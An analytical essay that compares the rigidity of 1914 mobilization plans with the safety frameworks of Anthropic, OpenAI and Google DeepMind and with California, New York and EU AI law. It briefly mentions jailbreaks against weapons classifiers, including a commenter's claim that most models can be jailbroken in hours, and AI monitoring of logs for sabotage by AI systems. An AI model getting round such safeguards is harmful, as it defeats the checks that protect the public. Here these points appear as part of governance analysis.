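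The Kaiser did get part of what he wanted. He insisted that the army stay out of Luxembourg for the time being, and Schuker points out that Moltke had to obey. Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, reproduces a telegram in which the Kaiser told King George V that "technical reasons" prevented him from countermanding the mobilization, but that he would not attack France and would use his troops elsewhere if Britain guaranteed French neutrality. So he accepted that the trains would run west, but still thought he could hold the army at the frontier. The offer came to nothing when George V replied that there had been a misunderstanding. According to Historydraft, the Kaiser then told Moltke that he could do what he wanted.

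After the war, General Hermann von Staab disputed Moltke's answer. Tsouras, a popular military historian, writes that Staab took it as an insult to his railway department and published a book in 1925 to show that he could have moved a million men, in four armies, to the east in ten days. Popular accounts call Staab the railway chief of 1914, but Wilhelm Groener held the post by then. The book doesn't prove that the plan was less rigid than Moltke claimed, though people often cite it as proof. Staab was defending his old department's reputation, and he had years to prepare tables that Moltke would have needed that evening. Moving four armies in ten days also doesn't show that they would have had supplies, orders and a workable campaign when they arrived.

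Staab's claim is still plausible as a statement about railways. The staff had maintained an eastern deployment plan until the winter of 1912–13, so less than two years earlier it had known how to send a large army east. If it had kept that plan up to date, Moltke could have given the Kaiser a different answer, whatever he thought of the idea.

### The case that the plans drove events

The British historian A. J. P. Taylor gave this view its usual name with his book *War by Timetable* (1969). Barbara Tuchman had already written in 1962 that the heads of state tried to back away at the last moment, "but the pull of military schedules dragged them forward."

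*The Cult of the Offensive and the Origins of the First World War* (Van Evera, 1984) attributes the influence of the mobilization schedules to a belief, common among European soldiers before 1914, that attacking gave an army a large advantage. If that is true, a country that moves first may win quickly, and one that moves late may lose everything. Even a small head start for the other side becomes alarming, so governments react faster and more strongly to each other's preparations. They also keep more secrets, because an enemy who learns their plans can do more damage. This leaves diplomats with less time and poorer information. Van Evera calls this cult of the offensive a principal cause of the war, one that created or magnified many of the dangers that historians blame for making the crisis uncontrollable.

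Much of July 1914 fits this account. Russia prepared in secret because it would be slow to mobilize and feared the consequences. Moltke watched and counted the days. German generals disagreed about whether the war would be short, but according to Stein they agreed that a powerful offensive was necessary. They were largely wrong about the technology. Trench warfare soon showed that defenders in prepared positions had the advantage, so waiting would have been safer than almost anyone believed.

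Schuker replies that in France and Britain the cult of the offensive affected strategy but never policy. In 1912 the French commander, Joseph Joffre, proposed advancing into Belgium to meet a German attack there. Raymond Poincaré, then prime minister, refused because the advance would alienate Britain. During the 1914 crisis, France pulled its troops back ten kilometers from the German border to show that it had no aggressive intentions. A government convinced that the first blow would decide the war would hardly have done that. Russia's leaders knew that their army was weaker than Germany's and had no reason to strike first.

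The theory that rigid plans forced the war fits Germany best, which was the only country whose plan required an immediate attack. But Germany had chosen that plan, and its civilian leaders had explicitly approved it. Even if the plan left them no choice in 1914, the theory doesn't explain why they had accepted such a plan.

### The case that leaders chose to risk war

Trachtenberg has argued against the timetable theory since 1991. As Schuker summarizes that early work, civilian leaders everywhere acted on political calculations and did not simply accept what the generals called technically necessary. The British military had no say, and the French army had little political influence. When the Russian chief of staff told Tsar Nicholas II that mobilization could not be stopped, he answered, "stop it all the same." Germany is the hardest case for this argument, because its generals had more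 prestige and had been calling for war for years, but civilians made the final decision there too.

The leaders also had a fair idea of the risks. Russia's government knew that Germany's hopes depended on mobilizing faster, so a Russian head start would put pressure on the Germans to act. Trachtenberg thinks the Russians would hardly have mobilized if their main aim had been to stop the crisis from escalating. He adds that stories about unstoppable schedules have always had a certain appeal because they excuse the politicians from blame.

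Holger Herwig also writes in *The Marne, 1914*, excerpted in Magistoria's *El labrador y la serpiente* (2020), that the deployment plans became central only after leaders had weighed their options and chosen war.

But Trachtenberg does think the military measures mattered. He finds power and much truth in the argument that Russia's general mobilization cut off a political process that would normally have ended in agreement. His reservation is that the danger of war had also started that process. Bethmann began to look for a settlement only when Russian preparations convinced him that war was close. Any threat serious enough to make him seek a settlement could also start the war. The threats Schelling describes, which a negotiator makes convincing by giving up control, have the same drawback.

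Schuker thinks this concedes too much. He complains that it returns to the old argument about railway timetables and discards half a century of careful research. Since only German mobilization unavoidably meant war, he thinks it matters little that Russia mobilized first, except that this let Bethmann present the war to German Social Democrats as defensive.

That argument is persuasive about who was responsible, but less so about the time pressure they faced. Even if Russia's mobilization order did not have to lead to war, the German plan gave Berlin a reason to act as if war were inevitable. Bethmann could have rejected that reasoning, but he would have had to give up an advantage on which his generals' whole strategy depended.

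### What did Germany's leaders want?

Copeland agrees that mobilization schedules did not push the politicians into war. He disagrees with Trachtenberg about what the Germans were trying to achieve, and builds on earlier work by the political scientist Jack Levy in ranking the outcomes that each government might have preferred. For Germany he considers five: the existing peace, a negotiated settlement of the crisis, a local war in the Balkans, a continental war with Austrian support, and a continental war without it. Copeland sets his own ranking against the one he attributes to Trachtenberg:

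| Germany's preference | As Copeland reads Trachtenberg | Copeland's own view |
|---|---|---|
| First | Local war | Continental war with Austria |
| Second | Negotiated peace | Local war |
| Third | Existing peace | Negotiated peace |
| Fourth | Continental war with Austria | Existing peace |
| Last | Continental war without Austria | Continental war without Austria |

In the first ranking, Germany is playing a game of chicken. It hopes the other side will back down, but would rather back down itself than go to war. In the second, it wants war, provided that Austria is with it and Russia gets the blame. The supposed motive was fear of Russia, whose army and railways were growing so fast that German leaders expected that they could not win a war a few years later.

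Copeland's first piece of evidence is that Germany had held Austria back during the Balkan Wars of 1912–13. In February 1913 Bethmann warned Vienna that it would be a grave error to force a solution just when a more favorable one might be in prospect, but in July 1914 he encouraged Austria to act. On 8 July his secretary, Kurt Riezler, recorded him in a diary as saying that if war did not come, Germany would "still" have the prospect of splitting France and Russia apart. Copeland infers that splitting them was the second-best result and war the best. One word is weak evidence for that inference, especially as Schuker describes the diary as first published in "bowdlerized excerpts."

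The declaration of war on Russia is harder to explain away. Germany expected no serious fighting with Russia for several weeks, so it had no military need to declare war on 1 August, and doing so ended any chance that Russia and Austria would settle. Copeland also cites a German official who reportedly feared that Russia would give in at the last minute, although the British ambassador in St. Petersburg heard of the remark through a neutral diplomat. Müller's diary is more direct evidence. It records that Moltke, after refusing to turn the army east, remarked bitterly that all they needed now was for Russia to back off as well.

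That remark is good evidence of what Moltke wanted, but weaker evidence of what Germany as a whole wanted, because the Kaiser he made it to was delighted at the prospect of a smaller war. Bethmann's message to Vienna on 30 July is also hard to reconcile with the view that the German government preferred continental war to any settlement. Schuker, who is otherwise close to Copeland, describes Bethmann as deliberately risking war to split his opponents, and not shrinking back when the opportunity for war came. This account fits the mixed evidence better than a fixed plan does, though it still places more responsibility on Germany than Trachtenberg would.

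If Copeland is right, a more flexible German plan would probably have changed little, because Germany's leaders would have refused a chance to avoid war. But if Trachtenberg is right that no government wanted a general war at the start, a few more days or one workable half-measure might have been enough to prevent one.

### Why earlier crises did not end in war

Mobilization plans had existed for decades by 1914, so they cannot by themselves explain why war came that summer. Gavin lists earlier crises over Morocco in 1905–6 and 1911 and over Bosnia in 1908–9, followed by the Balkan Wars of 1912 and 1913. All were very dangerous, but diplomacy ended each of them without a war between the great powers. In Cambridge Blog's *Beginning the Great War* (2014), a discussion of this puzzle that included the historian William Mulligan, the moderator noted that historians had recently begun to call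 the war improbable and to stress how stable the international system had been.

The closest comparison is the winter of 1912–13, when Austrian and Russian forces stood mobilized along their common border from December to March. Germany did not mobilize, and the crisis passed. Copeland argues that Germany chose to wait because its army was still expanding and its navy needed a wider Kiel Canal. Whatever the reason, two great powers mobilized without drawing in the others.

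But the plans of 1914 differed somewhat from those of 1912. Moltke gave up the eastern deployment during that same winter. Russia had changed its strategy in the spring of 1912, from holding its forces back in the interior to committing them on both the German and the Austrian fronts. When the next crisis came, Germany had one fewer option and more reason to worry about a Russian mobilization. The comparison rules out the idea that mobilization always led to war, but it does not show that the plans of 1914 were harmless.

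### What is left of the timetable theory

The plans did not cause the war. Gavin, Trachtenberg, Copeland and Schuker largely agree on this, although they disagree about much else. Leaders could have refused to mobilize, and some orders were withdrawn or suspended for a time. Gavin concludes that political tensions and rivalries caused the war, including German ambitions, French hopes of recovering Alsace and Lorraine, Austrian fear of Serbian nationalism, and Russian designs on the declining Ottoman Empire. He accepts, however, that belief in a short, decisive war made governments more willing to gamble.

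The plans did make a gamble more dangerous once leaders had decided to take it. They shortened the time for negotiation, especially in Germany, where the attack on Liège had to follow almost immediately. They also removed the options between doing nothing and risking a general war. Russia could not threaten only Austria without weakening itself against Germany, and Germany could not fight only Russia. The lack of a limited option did more harm in Russia's case, because its partial mobilization appears to have helped change Bethmann's mind before general mobilization replaced it.

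Railways did not make these gaps inevitable. Bechet counts seventeen French war plans between 1871 and 1914, and Germany revised its own every year. The elder Moltke switched his main effort between east and west as weapons and politics changed, and Schlieffen later kept a plan for each front. The rigidity of 1914 came largely from the German staff's decision to stop maintaining an alternative. This saved work, and the staff no longer expected to need one. The plans did not hold for long once fighting started. Schuker writes that the roads and railways of Belgium and northern France could carry only 22 of the 33 army corps that the German right wing needed, and attributes the French success in stopping the Germans on the Marne to improvisation and luck.

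Better communication might have helped as much as better plans. Europe in 1914 had no regular place for rival leaders to talk, and Gavin finds that allies, and even departments of the same government, often knew little about each other's intentions. He suggests that stronger institutions might have kept the crisis from becoming a general war, even if the rivalries behind it remained. The Russian ministers who approved a partial mobilization on 25 July simply needed an officer to tell them how it would affect a full mobilization.

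## How tightly do AI companies' policies and the law bind today?

The leading AI companies' safety frameworks contain few fixed responses, and the people who would carry out a response usually also decide whether it applies. An AI executive in December 2026 would therefore seldom be stuck as Moltke was in 1914, when he could not send the German army east because he had no current plan for it.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is at version 3.4, in effect since 8 July, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is at version 3.1, published in April. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was replacing it. OpenAI still used the 2025 thresholds when it classified its Astra model in September. In late September, it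 wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still "working on a framework" for safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments about a system's risks. By early December, OpenAI appears not to have published a finished replacement for the *Preparedness Framework*.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggers | Four thresholds, for weapons (two), sabotage by AI and automated research | "High" and "Critical" thresholds for weapons, hacking and AI self-improvement | Capability levels linked to severe risks |
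| Response | Planned safeguards and public risk reports | Safeguards before release at High, and during development at Critical | A mitigation plan prepared in advance |
| Who decides | CEO and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group | Internal governance bodies |
| Is a pause required? | Only in two situations that depend on rivals | Yes, at Critical | Launch waits for an internal review |
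| What ends it | A strong safety case, matching rivals' safeguards, or losing the lead | Specifying adequate safeguards | Approval of the safety case |
| Changing the text | Board approves after consulting a trust | Company updates it as it learns | Company updates it as it learns |

### Deciding that a threshold has been met

Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows how much judgment a trigger can involve. A model reaches the threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five. Anthropic also counts the threshold as reached if it observes or expects a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, meaning a doubling of the rate. In its example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. At double the rate, two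 years' progress would fit into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

To apply this test, Anthropic has to compare the current rate of progress with the rate it would expect if AI had contributed little to research, a rate nobody can observe. It must also judge it plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, accounts for much of the doubling, and likely that the trend will lead to even faster progress. In July 2026 the company added that constant or slowing progress would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Anthropic says the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize."

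Four months later, Anthropic declared the threshold met. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that it did so on 10 November, in a filing for prospective investors, based on what it expected from future models. According to a document dated the day before, the company's newest released model did not meet the threshold. Both statements can be true, because the policy allows a decision based on expectation. But no outsider could have worked out from the policy when Anthropic would declare the threshold met. METR, which had access to internal data, thought it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold in July (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

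OpenAI has a more exact test for its Critical level of AI self-improvement, but the test would give a late warning. A model meets it by producing a generational improvement in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and keeping up that pace for several months. OpenAI's example is making the step from its o1 model to o3 in about four weeks. If "several months" means three, OpenAI would have gone through about three such generations before the model met the test. An AI agent better than any human research scientist would also reach the Critical level. That could happen sooner, but OpenAI would have to judge whether an agent was that capable.

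At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and how to respond. The officer also makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application." If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models pose similar risks anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve.

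OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations that the company's leaders can accept or reject, with oversight from a board committee. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter analysis, calls the company's new governance section "thin" and says the framework relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability. Outsiders can comment on all three companies' decisions, as METR has at length, but the policies don't give outsiders the power to declare that a trigger has fired.

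### What has to happen next

For each threshold, Anthropic's policy sets out what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do, and a stricter standard that it recommends for the whole industry. If a model could help people with basic technical training make a known type of chemical or biological weapon, Anthropic plans to keep protections at least as strong as its current ones.

Anthropic's plans for automated research are more ambitious. It would log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious behavior by staff or AI systems. It would also pursue unconventional security research, examine its models' alignment systematically, and publish risk reports with outside review. It could do all of this while continuing to train models. The standard it recommends for the industry is much harder to meet, because a developer would have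 to argue convincingly that not even a team backed by a leading state could use the model, or a stolen copy, to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says of these recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

Reaching a threshold therefore doesn't oblige Anthropic to pause, and the promise to do so implied by its first policy no longer applies. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer, but it is as free to decide as it would be without a policy.

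OpenAI's framework is stricter. A model that reaches a High threshold needs safeguards before release, and suitable security while OpenAI is developing it. In biology, for example, a model reaches High if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, and Critical if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. At Critical, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

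On a literal reading, the halt ends once OpenAI has specified the safeguards, even if nobody has built them. The framework separately requires safeguards during development that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, so a specification alone probably wouldn't be enough to resume, but OpenAI judges what is sufficient. It is also unclear whether "further development" means work on the model that crossed the threshold or on every model of similar ability.

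Google DeepMind's approach is to prepare a mitigation plan for each capability level before a model reaches it. Its summary, *Frontier safety*, says the company will involve outside parties "where required or appropriate." Version 3.0 of the policy, from September 2025, provided for a safety case review before the external launch of a model that had reached a relevant level, and extended such reviews to some large-scale internal uses. Version 3.1 raised the security standard for misuse risks. The new standard starts from the second of five security levels defined by the research institute RAND and adds measures against insiders and well-funded criminal or terrorist groups.

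In the earlier example, a company's unfinished model starts to pass weapons tests just after a break-in. If the model could coach novices, Anthropic could finish the training but would have to apply its existing protections at release. OpenAI could also finish the training if its security met the High standard, which the break-in might put in doubt. If the tests instead suggested that the model could help an expert design a new pathogen, OpenAI would have to stop the training. Anthropic would extend its protections to more kinds of use and tell policymakers what it had learned about the threat.

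### Clauses about competitors

OpenAI's competitor clause, under the heading "marginal risk," lets the company lower its own requirements in an area if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has produced a model with High or Critical capabilities in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. This last condition requires little if the other developer has almost no safeguards.

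Under Anthropic's policy, by contrast, rivals' behavior triggers the obligation instead of lifting it. The company promises to delay development and deployment in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for automated research. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor is close. It must then wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has "strong evidence" that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make that argument. It must then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

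The situation that worries people most, a close race in which somebody is careless, falls between these two. Suppose Anthropic has two near rivals, one with excellent safeguards and one that publishes nothing about its safeguards. Anthropic isn't clearly in the lead, and it lacks strong evidence about the secretive company, so neither promise requires it to delay. If a competitor adopts a much better precaution that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic also commits to making "a significant effort" to match it, but not necessarily to delaying anything.

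Information is usually poor in a crisis. If OpenAI cannot confirm what a rival has done, its full requirements stay in place, so it runs more risk of stopping when it should have carried on. Anthropic is not required to delay in that situation, which gives it more risk of continuing when it should have stopped.

Google DeepMind has been less precise. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it described certain measures as recommendations for the industry as a whole and warned that its own adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other organizations adopted similar ones. It set no test for deciding when enough of them had done so.

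### How quickly a company can change its policy

Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to its safety policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The trust can object but cannot veto the text. Anthropic promises to publish each new version, with a record of the changes, by the day it takes effect. No minimum notice applies, so a new rule could take effect the same day the board approves it. The company issued five versions between February and July 2026. Most of the changes after the February rewrite were modest, and some added obligations, such as a power for the trust to request outside reviews.

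Some of the earlier revisions were a response to rigidity. Anthropic's first policy required a full round of tests every three months. In 2024 the company admitted finishing one round three days late, but said the extra time had produced better tests. It found that the schedule pushed staff to test often rather than more thoroughly, and extended the interval to six months. The company also stopped fixing its tests in advance, because such tests could miss new dangers or raise the alarm too early. Its current policy describes lists of specific controls for future models as "overly rigid" and calls for a convincing argument about safety instead.

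These problems were minor, and Anthropic said they posed minimal risk. Still, they are among the few documented cases in which an AI safety policy required a company to do something it thought was worse for safety. Anthropic fixed this by removing detail from the policy, which also made it harder for outsiders to tell whether the company was complying.

OpenAI calls its framework a "living document" in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), most of the document dates from 2023, when many of the dangers it covers were still theoretical. Google DeepMind has published four versions of its own framework since May 2024, seven to nine months apart.

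### What the law adds

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. It covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that explains, among other things, how it sets thresholds for catastrophic risk and what it does when a model reaches them. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. SB 53 makes a company follow its own framework, but it doesn't set any risk thresholds or require a pause.

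SB 53 doesn't make changes difficult either. A company must review its framework every year, and if it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new text with a justification. Anthropic's own rule is stricter because it requires publication by the date the change takes effect. SB 53 also gives companies a reason to make fewer and vaguer promises, since each promise is one they could break, and it is hard to prove that a vague one was broken.

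The companies have also written separate documents for regulators, which makes it harder to tell what they are legally bound to do. Anthropic says that it deals with the requirements of laws such as SB 53 "in separate compliance frameworks." OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet the Californian and European rules. It covers models that OpenAI has deployed externally and, for some risks, internally. OpenAI calls its Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach but says that the Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond current legal requirements. The instruction to halt development at the Critical threshold may be one of them. A regulator could argue that the two documents belong together, but a company under pressure could reply that the law doesn't require the halt.

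New York's RAISE Act does not yet bind anyone, as it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would bring it close to California's law. Like that law, it requires large developers to publish and follow a framework. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

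The European Union's AI Act goes further, requiring providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. An accompanying code of practice sets out how. Signing is voluntary, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed. Signatories must write a framework, follow it, and send any update to the EU's AI Office within five business days of confirming it. They may go ahead with developing, selling or using a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. The companies write their own criteria for acceptable risk, so these limits are still partly self-imposed.

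Under the EU AI Act, however, the European Commission can disagree with a provider's judgment. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate a model, and require a provider to restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's power is less certain before a model reaches the market, because the act excludes research, testing and development done before then. But the EU's code of practice asks signatories to manage risk during development too, so whether the Commission could stop a training run could be disputed.

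The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is voluntary because it has no enforcer. The *Pacing the Frontier* letter, which Axios says all the frontier AI companies signed, is also voluntary.

### Are these policies too loose to be rigid?

Critics would say that the fear of rigidity is misplaced because the policies contain so few firm commitments. The fullest evidence comes from *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the December 2025 study that found many commitments too vague to predict what a company would do. It scored twelve companies on how they identified, analyzed, treated and governed risks, using 65 criteria based on risk management in safety-critical industries. It found that almost none set numerical limits on acceptable risk or stated the capability thresholds at which they would pause development.

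METR's comparison of twelve frameworks in the same month found conditions for halting development in eight of them. This result seems more favorable because METR recorded whether a framework had such a provision, while the December study graded how well it was specified. A sentence saying that a company may pause if it considers the risk unacceptable could meet METR's standard and still fail the December study's stricter one.

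Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both revised their texts since then, so the study is a better guide to OpenAI, whose published framework hasn't changed. Anthropic's revision moved further from fixed thresholds for pausing. A standard tied to rivals is also harder to check than an absolute one, because an outsider can't tell whether Anthropic must delay without knowing what Anthropic has built, what every close competitor is building, and how well those competitors protect what they build.

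The reply to the critics is that a company faces constraints beyond its written policy. Anthropic shares unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, lets staff report suspected violations anonymously, and promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to keep them from raising safety concerns in public. If an executive stretched the policy, employees who had read the evidence could notice and report it. Outside reviewers can publish their disagreements, as METR did. A company that sells shares to the public can also face liability for misleading investors, whatever its safety policy allows.

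There is some evidence that this last pressure works. Between 26 October and 10 November 2026, Anthropic twice revised what its investor filings said about accelerating research. It first added that it had previously failed to notice an acceleration until afterward, and then that it had met its threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic appears to have disclosed the news under its duty to inform investors before it did so under its safety policy.

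These pressures mostly produce disclosure. They discourage companies from hiding a decision or contradicting an earlier statement, but they don't specify what a company should do when a model turns out to be dangerous. They can also conflict, since investors who want to know about a risk may not want the company to stop work because of it. The critics are right about the written policies of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which leave nearly every drastic decision open, but less so about OpenAI's.

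### What could force a company to act in a crisis

OpenAI's halt at a Critical threshold is the clearest candidate for a dangerously rigid commitment. It applies during development, it has no intermediate step, and its competitor clause requires evidence that might take weeks to collect. If a false alarm triggered the halt, or if OpenAI needed to train a model further to fix that model, the company would have to break its policy, interpret it generously or rewrite it. Its leaders could do any of these quickly, and they also decide whether the threshold has been reached, so the halt is unlikely ever to bind them against their will.

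Anthropic's promise to delay could also bind, but only if the company was well ahead or all its close rivals were demonstrably careful. A delay would then be fairly safe, because no reckless competitor would be close to overtaking it. It would be dangerous if Anthropic misjudged its rivals. For example, the company might wrongly believe it was far ahead and hold back while a less careful one caught up, although the promise would lapse once it noticed.

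Rules that hold back a release until safeguards are ready would bind more often, at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They usually do little damage, because a company can release the model next month if it turns out to be safe. The delay would do more damage if defenders needed the model immediately, for instance to find and fix software flaws that attackers were already exploiting.

A Commission order to withdraw a model is the only drastic response that a company could not cancel by editing its own policy. The order would affect customers who depend on the model, and the company would have to persuade officials or a court to lift it. But officials would consider the particular case before issuing an order, and they are not obliged to issue one when a model reaches a given score.

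Deadlines for reporting incidents leave companies the least room for choice. A company in California may have a day to tell the authorities about a dangerous incident, even if its engineers don't yet understand what happened. Reporting so early could distract them at a bad moment or spread a mistaken account, but it doesn't commit anyone to stopping, deleting or releasing anything. The obligations that bind companies most tightly are therefore mild, and companies can most easily reinterpret or rewrite the drastic ones.

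## What happened when AI companies reached their own thresholds?

Anthropic and OpenAI have both built models that reached one of their own thresholds, or came so close that nobody could tell whether they had. Anthropic followed its policy when the required safeguards were practical and rewrote it when they weren't. OpenAI stopped some of its training twice in 2026, mostly for reasons unrelated to the thresholds in its framework. Neither company appears to have taken a drastic step against its leaders' judgment because a written rule required it.

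### Anthropic's third safety level

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and, for the first time, applied the protections of its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Anthropic had designed this level for models that could help people with fairly modest resources and expertise make chemical or biological weapons. It had not shown that Claude Opus 4 could do this, but Karnofsky explains in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it applied the protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low.

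Anthropic wrote that by February 2026 its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly and easily. Those tests were therefore no longer informative. The company also supported a long study in a real laboratory, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are already available by the time such studies finish.

More than nine months after the activation, and after a well-funded randomized trial, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky calls this the "grey zone," where a developer can show neither that a system's risk is low nor that it is high. He now thinks he and METR were mistaken in 2023 to expect that a company would cross a single recognizable line, early enough to prevent serious risk but late enough to persuade governments to act.

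Anthropic could act without being sure that its model had crossed the threshold because the response was moderate. It added protections, which it considered a reasonable burden on its operations, and kept selling the model. If the model had not crossed the threshold, the company wasted some effort and annoyed some customers. The same uncertainty would have been much harder to accept if the threshold had required a halt.

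The main new defense was a set of classifiers, AI systems that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous exchanges about weapons. They are meant to withstand jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. According to Karnofsky, researchers worked on these classifiers largely because the policy pressured them to.

Much of the remaining work was organizational. Engineers had to build the classifiers into Anthropic's products and keep them cheap to run. Other staff had to handle complaints about blocked requests that were harmless, decide which customers deserved exemptions, and make sure that partner companies offering the model on their own platforms ran the same checks. These people had different managers and priorities. Karnofsky believes that without something like the RSP, only some of them would have cared about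 jailbreaks, which would have left the defenses weak. Anthropic had also published a report explaining why its safeguards met the standard. When somebody later proposed loosening a check, colleagues often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in the next update.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post was unimpressed, arguing that anyone can jailbreak practically any model with about ten hours of effort, a trivial delay for someone seriously trying to build a biological weapon. The commenter admitted to having spent only about five hours on the question. Both views could be right, since Karnofsky claims only that the defenses are better than they would otherwise have been, and he isn't sure they were worth all the effort. Neither offers a measurement. But Karnofsky credited the old policy with this success while arguing for replacing it, which makes his testimony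 more convincing.

### The security standard

Anthropic also had to protect the model's weights, and it narrowed this security standard eight days before activating ASL-3. Version 2.2 of its policy, which took effect on 14 May 2025, no longer required the company to be able to stop sophisticated insiders, such as employees who already had access to the systems that handle the weights.

Karnofsky recalls that people disagreed about what the standard meant. Some thought Anthropic was trying to stop even technically skilled employees with authorized access from stealing the weights. He considers that goal unrealistic in the time the company had. Others thought the standard was less demanding, and he thinks Anthropic would probably have met that version even without its most ambitious new measure, a limit on how fast data can leave the company's systems. The limit makes a file as large as a trained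 model slow to steal.

The standard was either too hard to meet in time or fairly easy, depending on who read it, and Anthropic settled on the easier reading a week before it had to comply. This may have been the right decision. Holding back a model until the company could stop its own trusted engineers would have been costly, and the classifiers did not depend on stopping them. But a company about to launch a product has an incentive to find its rules unreasonable, and an outsider could not tell whether Anthropic had corrected a mistake or excused itself from a promise. Anthropic could have avoided much of this suspicion by clarifying the standard a year earlier.

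### Ruling out automated research

According to GovAI, Anthropic's policy at the time also had two thresholds for AI research. A model would reach the lower one if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic, and the higher one if it could dramatically accelerate AI progress. At the lower threshold, the company had promised to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level.

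When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it could no longer determine from automated tests alone whether the model had reached the threshold. It also surveyed 18 of its staff, most of them heavy users of its coding tools, and none thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher. Three months later, Anthropic reported in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (the safety document that accompanies a model) that the model had done so well on most of the automated tests that they no longer helped to rule the threshold out. The company again relied partly on a survey, in which none of the 16 respondents thought the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools built around it.

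People who work with a model every day probably know more about its weaknesses than a saturated test can reveal. Still, 16 employees are a small sample, and they work for a company that would prefer a particular answer. The question also sets a high bar, because a model might do most of a research team's work and still do a few tasks too badly to replace any one member.

After Opus 4.5, Anthropic promised to write sabotage risk reports for all its more capable future models, to the standard that the lower threshold would have required, and it published one for Opus 4.6. As with ASL-3, the company couldn't tell whether a model had crossed the threshold, but the response was manageable enough that it went ahead anyway.

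Less than three weeks after releasing Opus 4.6, Anthropic replaced the policy. Version 3 has a single threshold for AI research, set at roughly the level of the higher threshold in the old policy. GovAI notes that the new policy no longer includes the promise of an affirmative case. Anthropic still publishes risk reports that may contain some of the same information.

### Why Anthropic stopped promising to pause

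The higher thresholds were different because there was no easy way to respond to them. Anthropic had left the safeguards for these thresholds largely undefined, but people generally understood that it would have to protect its model weights against state-backed hackers. Its leaders thought its models had a reasonable chance of reaching these thresholds within two years. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky writes that he saw only two ways to be ready in time. Anthropic could pause development, possibly for years, or put security so far ahead of everything else that the effect would be similar.

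As evidence, both he and Anthropic cite RAND's judgment that its fifth and highest security level is "currently not possible." This is weaker evidence than it seems, because GovAI equates the next standard in Anthropic's old policy with RAND's fourth level, which is meant to stop theft by states but is less demanding than the fifth. The fourth level may also have been out of reach, but the quotation doesn't establish that.

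According to Karnofsky, the impossible target also failed to motivate anyone. Preparation for ASL-3 had been urgent and focused. For the next level, staff could gamble on long shots that would probably waste resources, or make small improvements and hope the requirement would not apply soon. He compares this to a five-kilometer race, which he runs faster when he tries to beat his personal record than when he tries to beat the world record. Schelling's account of threats also implies that an impossible target does not motivate people.

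Karnofsky thinks the pressure to find that models fell short of the higher thresholds also distorted risk assessment and affected judgments about whether the safeguards were on track. Under version 3, a risk report describes the level of risk, and an alarming conclusion no longer forces the company to stop, which he expects will make honesty easier.

He might have accepted the damage if a pause had greatly benefited the public. But Anthropic would probably have had to stop while it was in the grey zone, unable to prove that its models were dangerous. He expected most people to see the pause as a false alarm. Other developers would carry on, and would probably find it easier to raise money and recruit. Anthropic would also lose influence, because a call for everyone to stop is more believable from a company that is in the lead.

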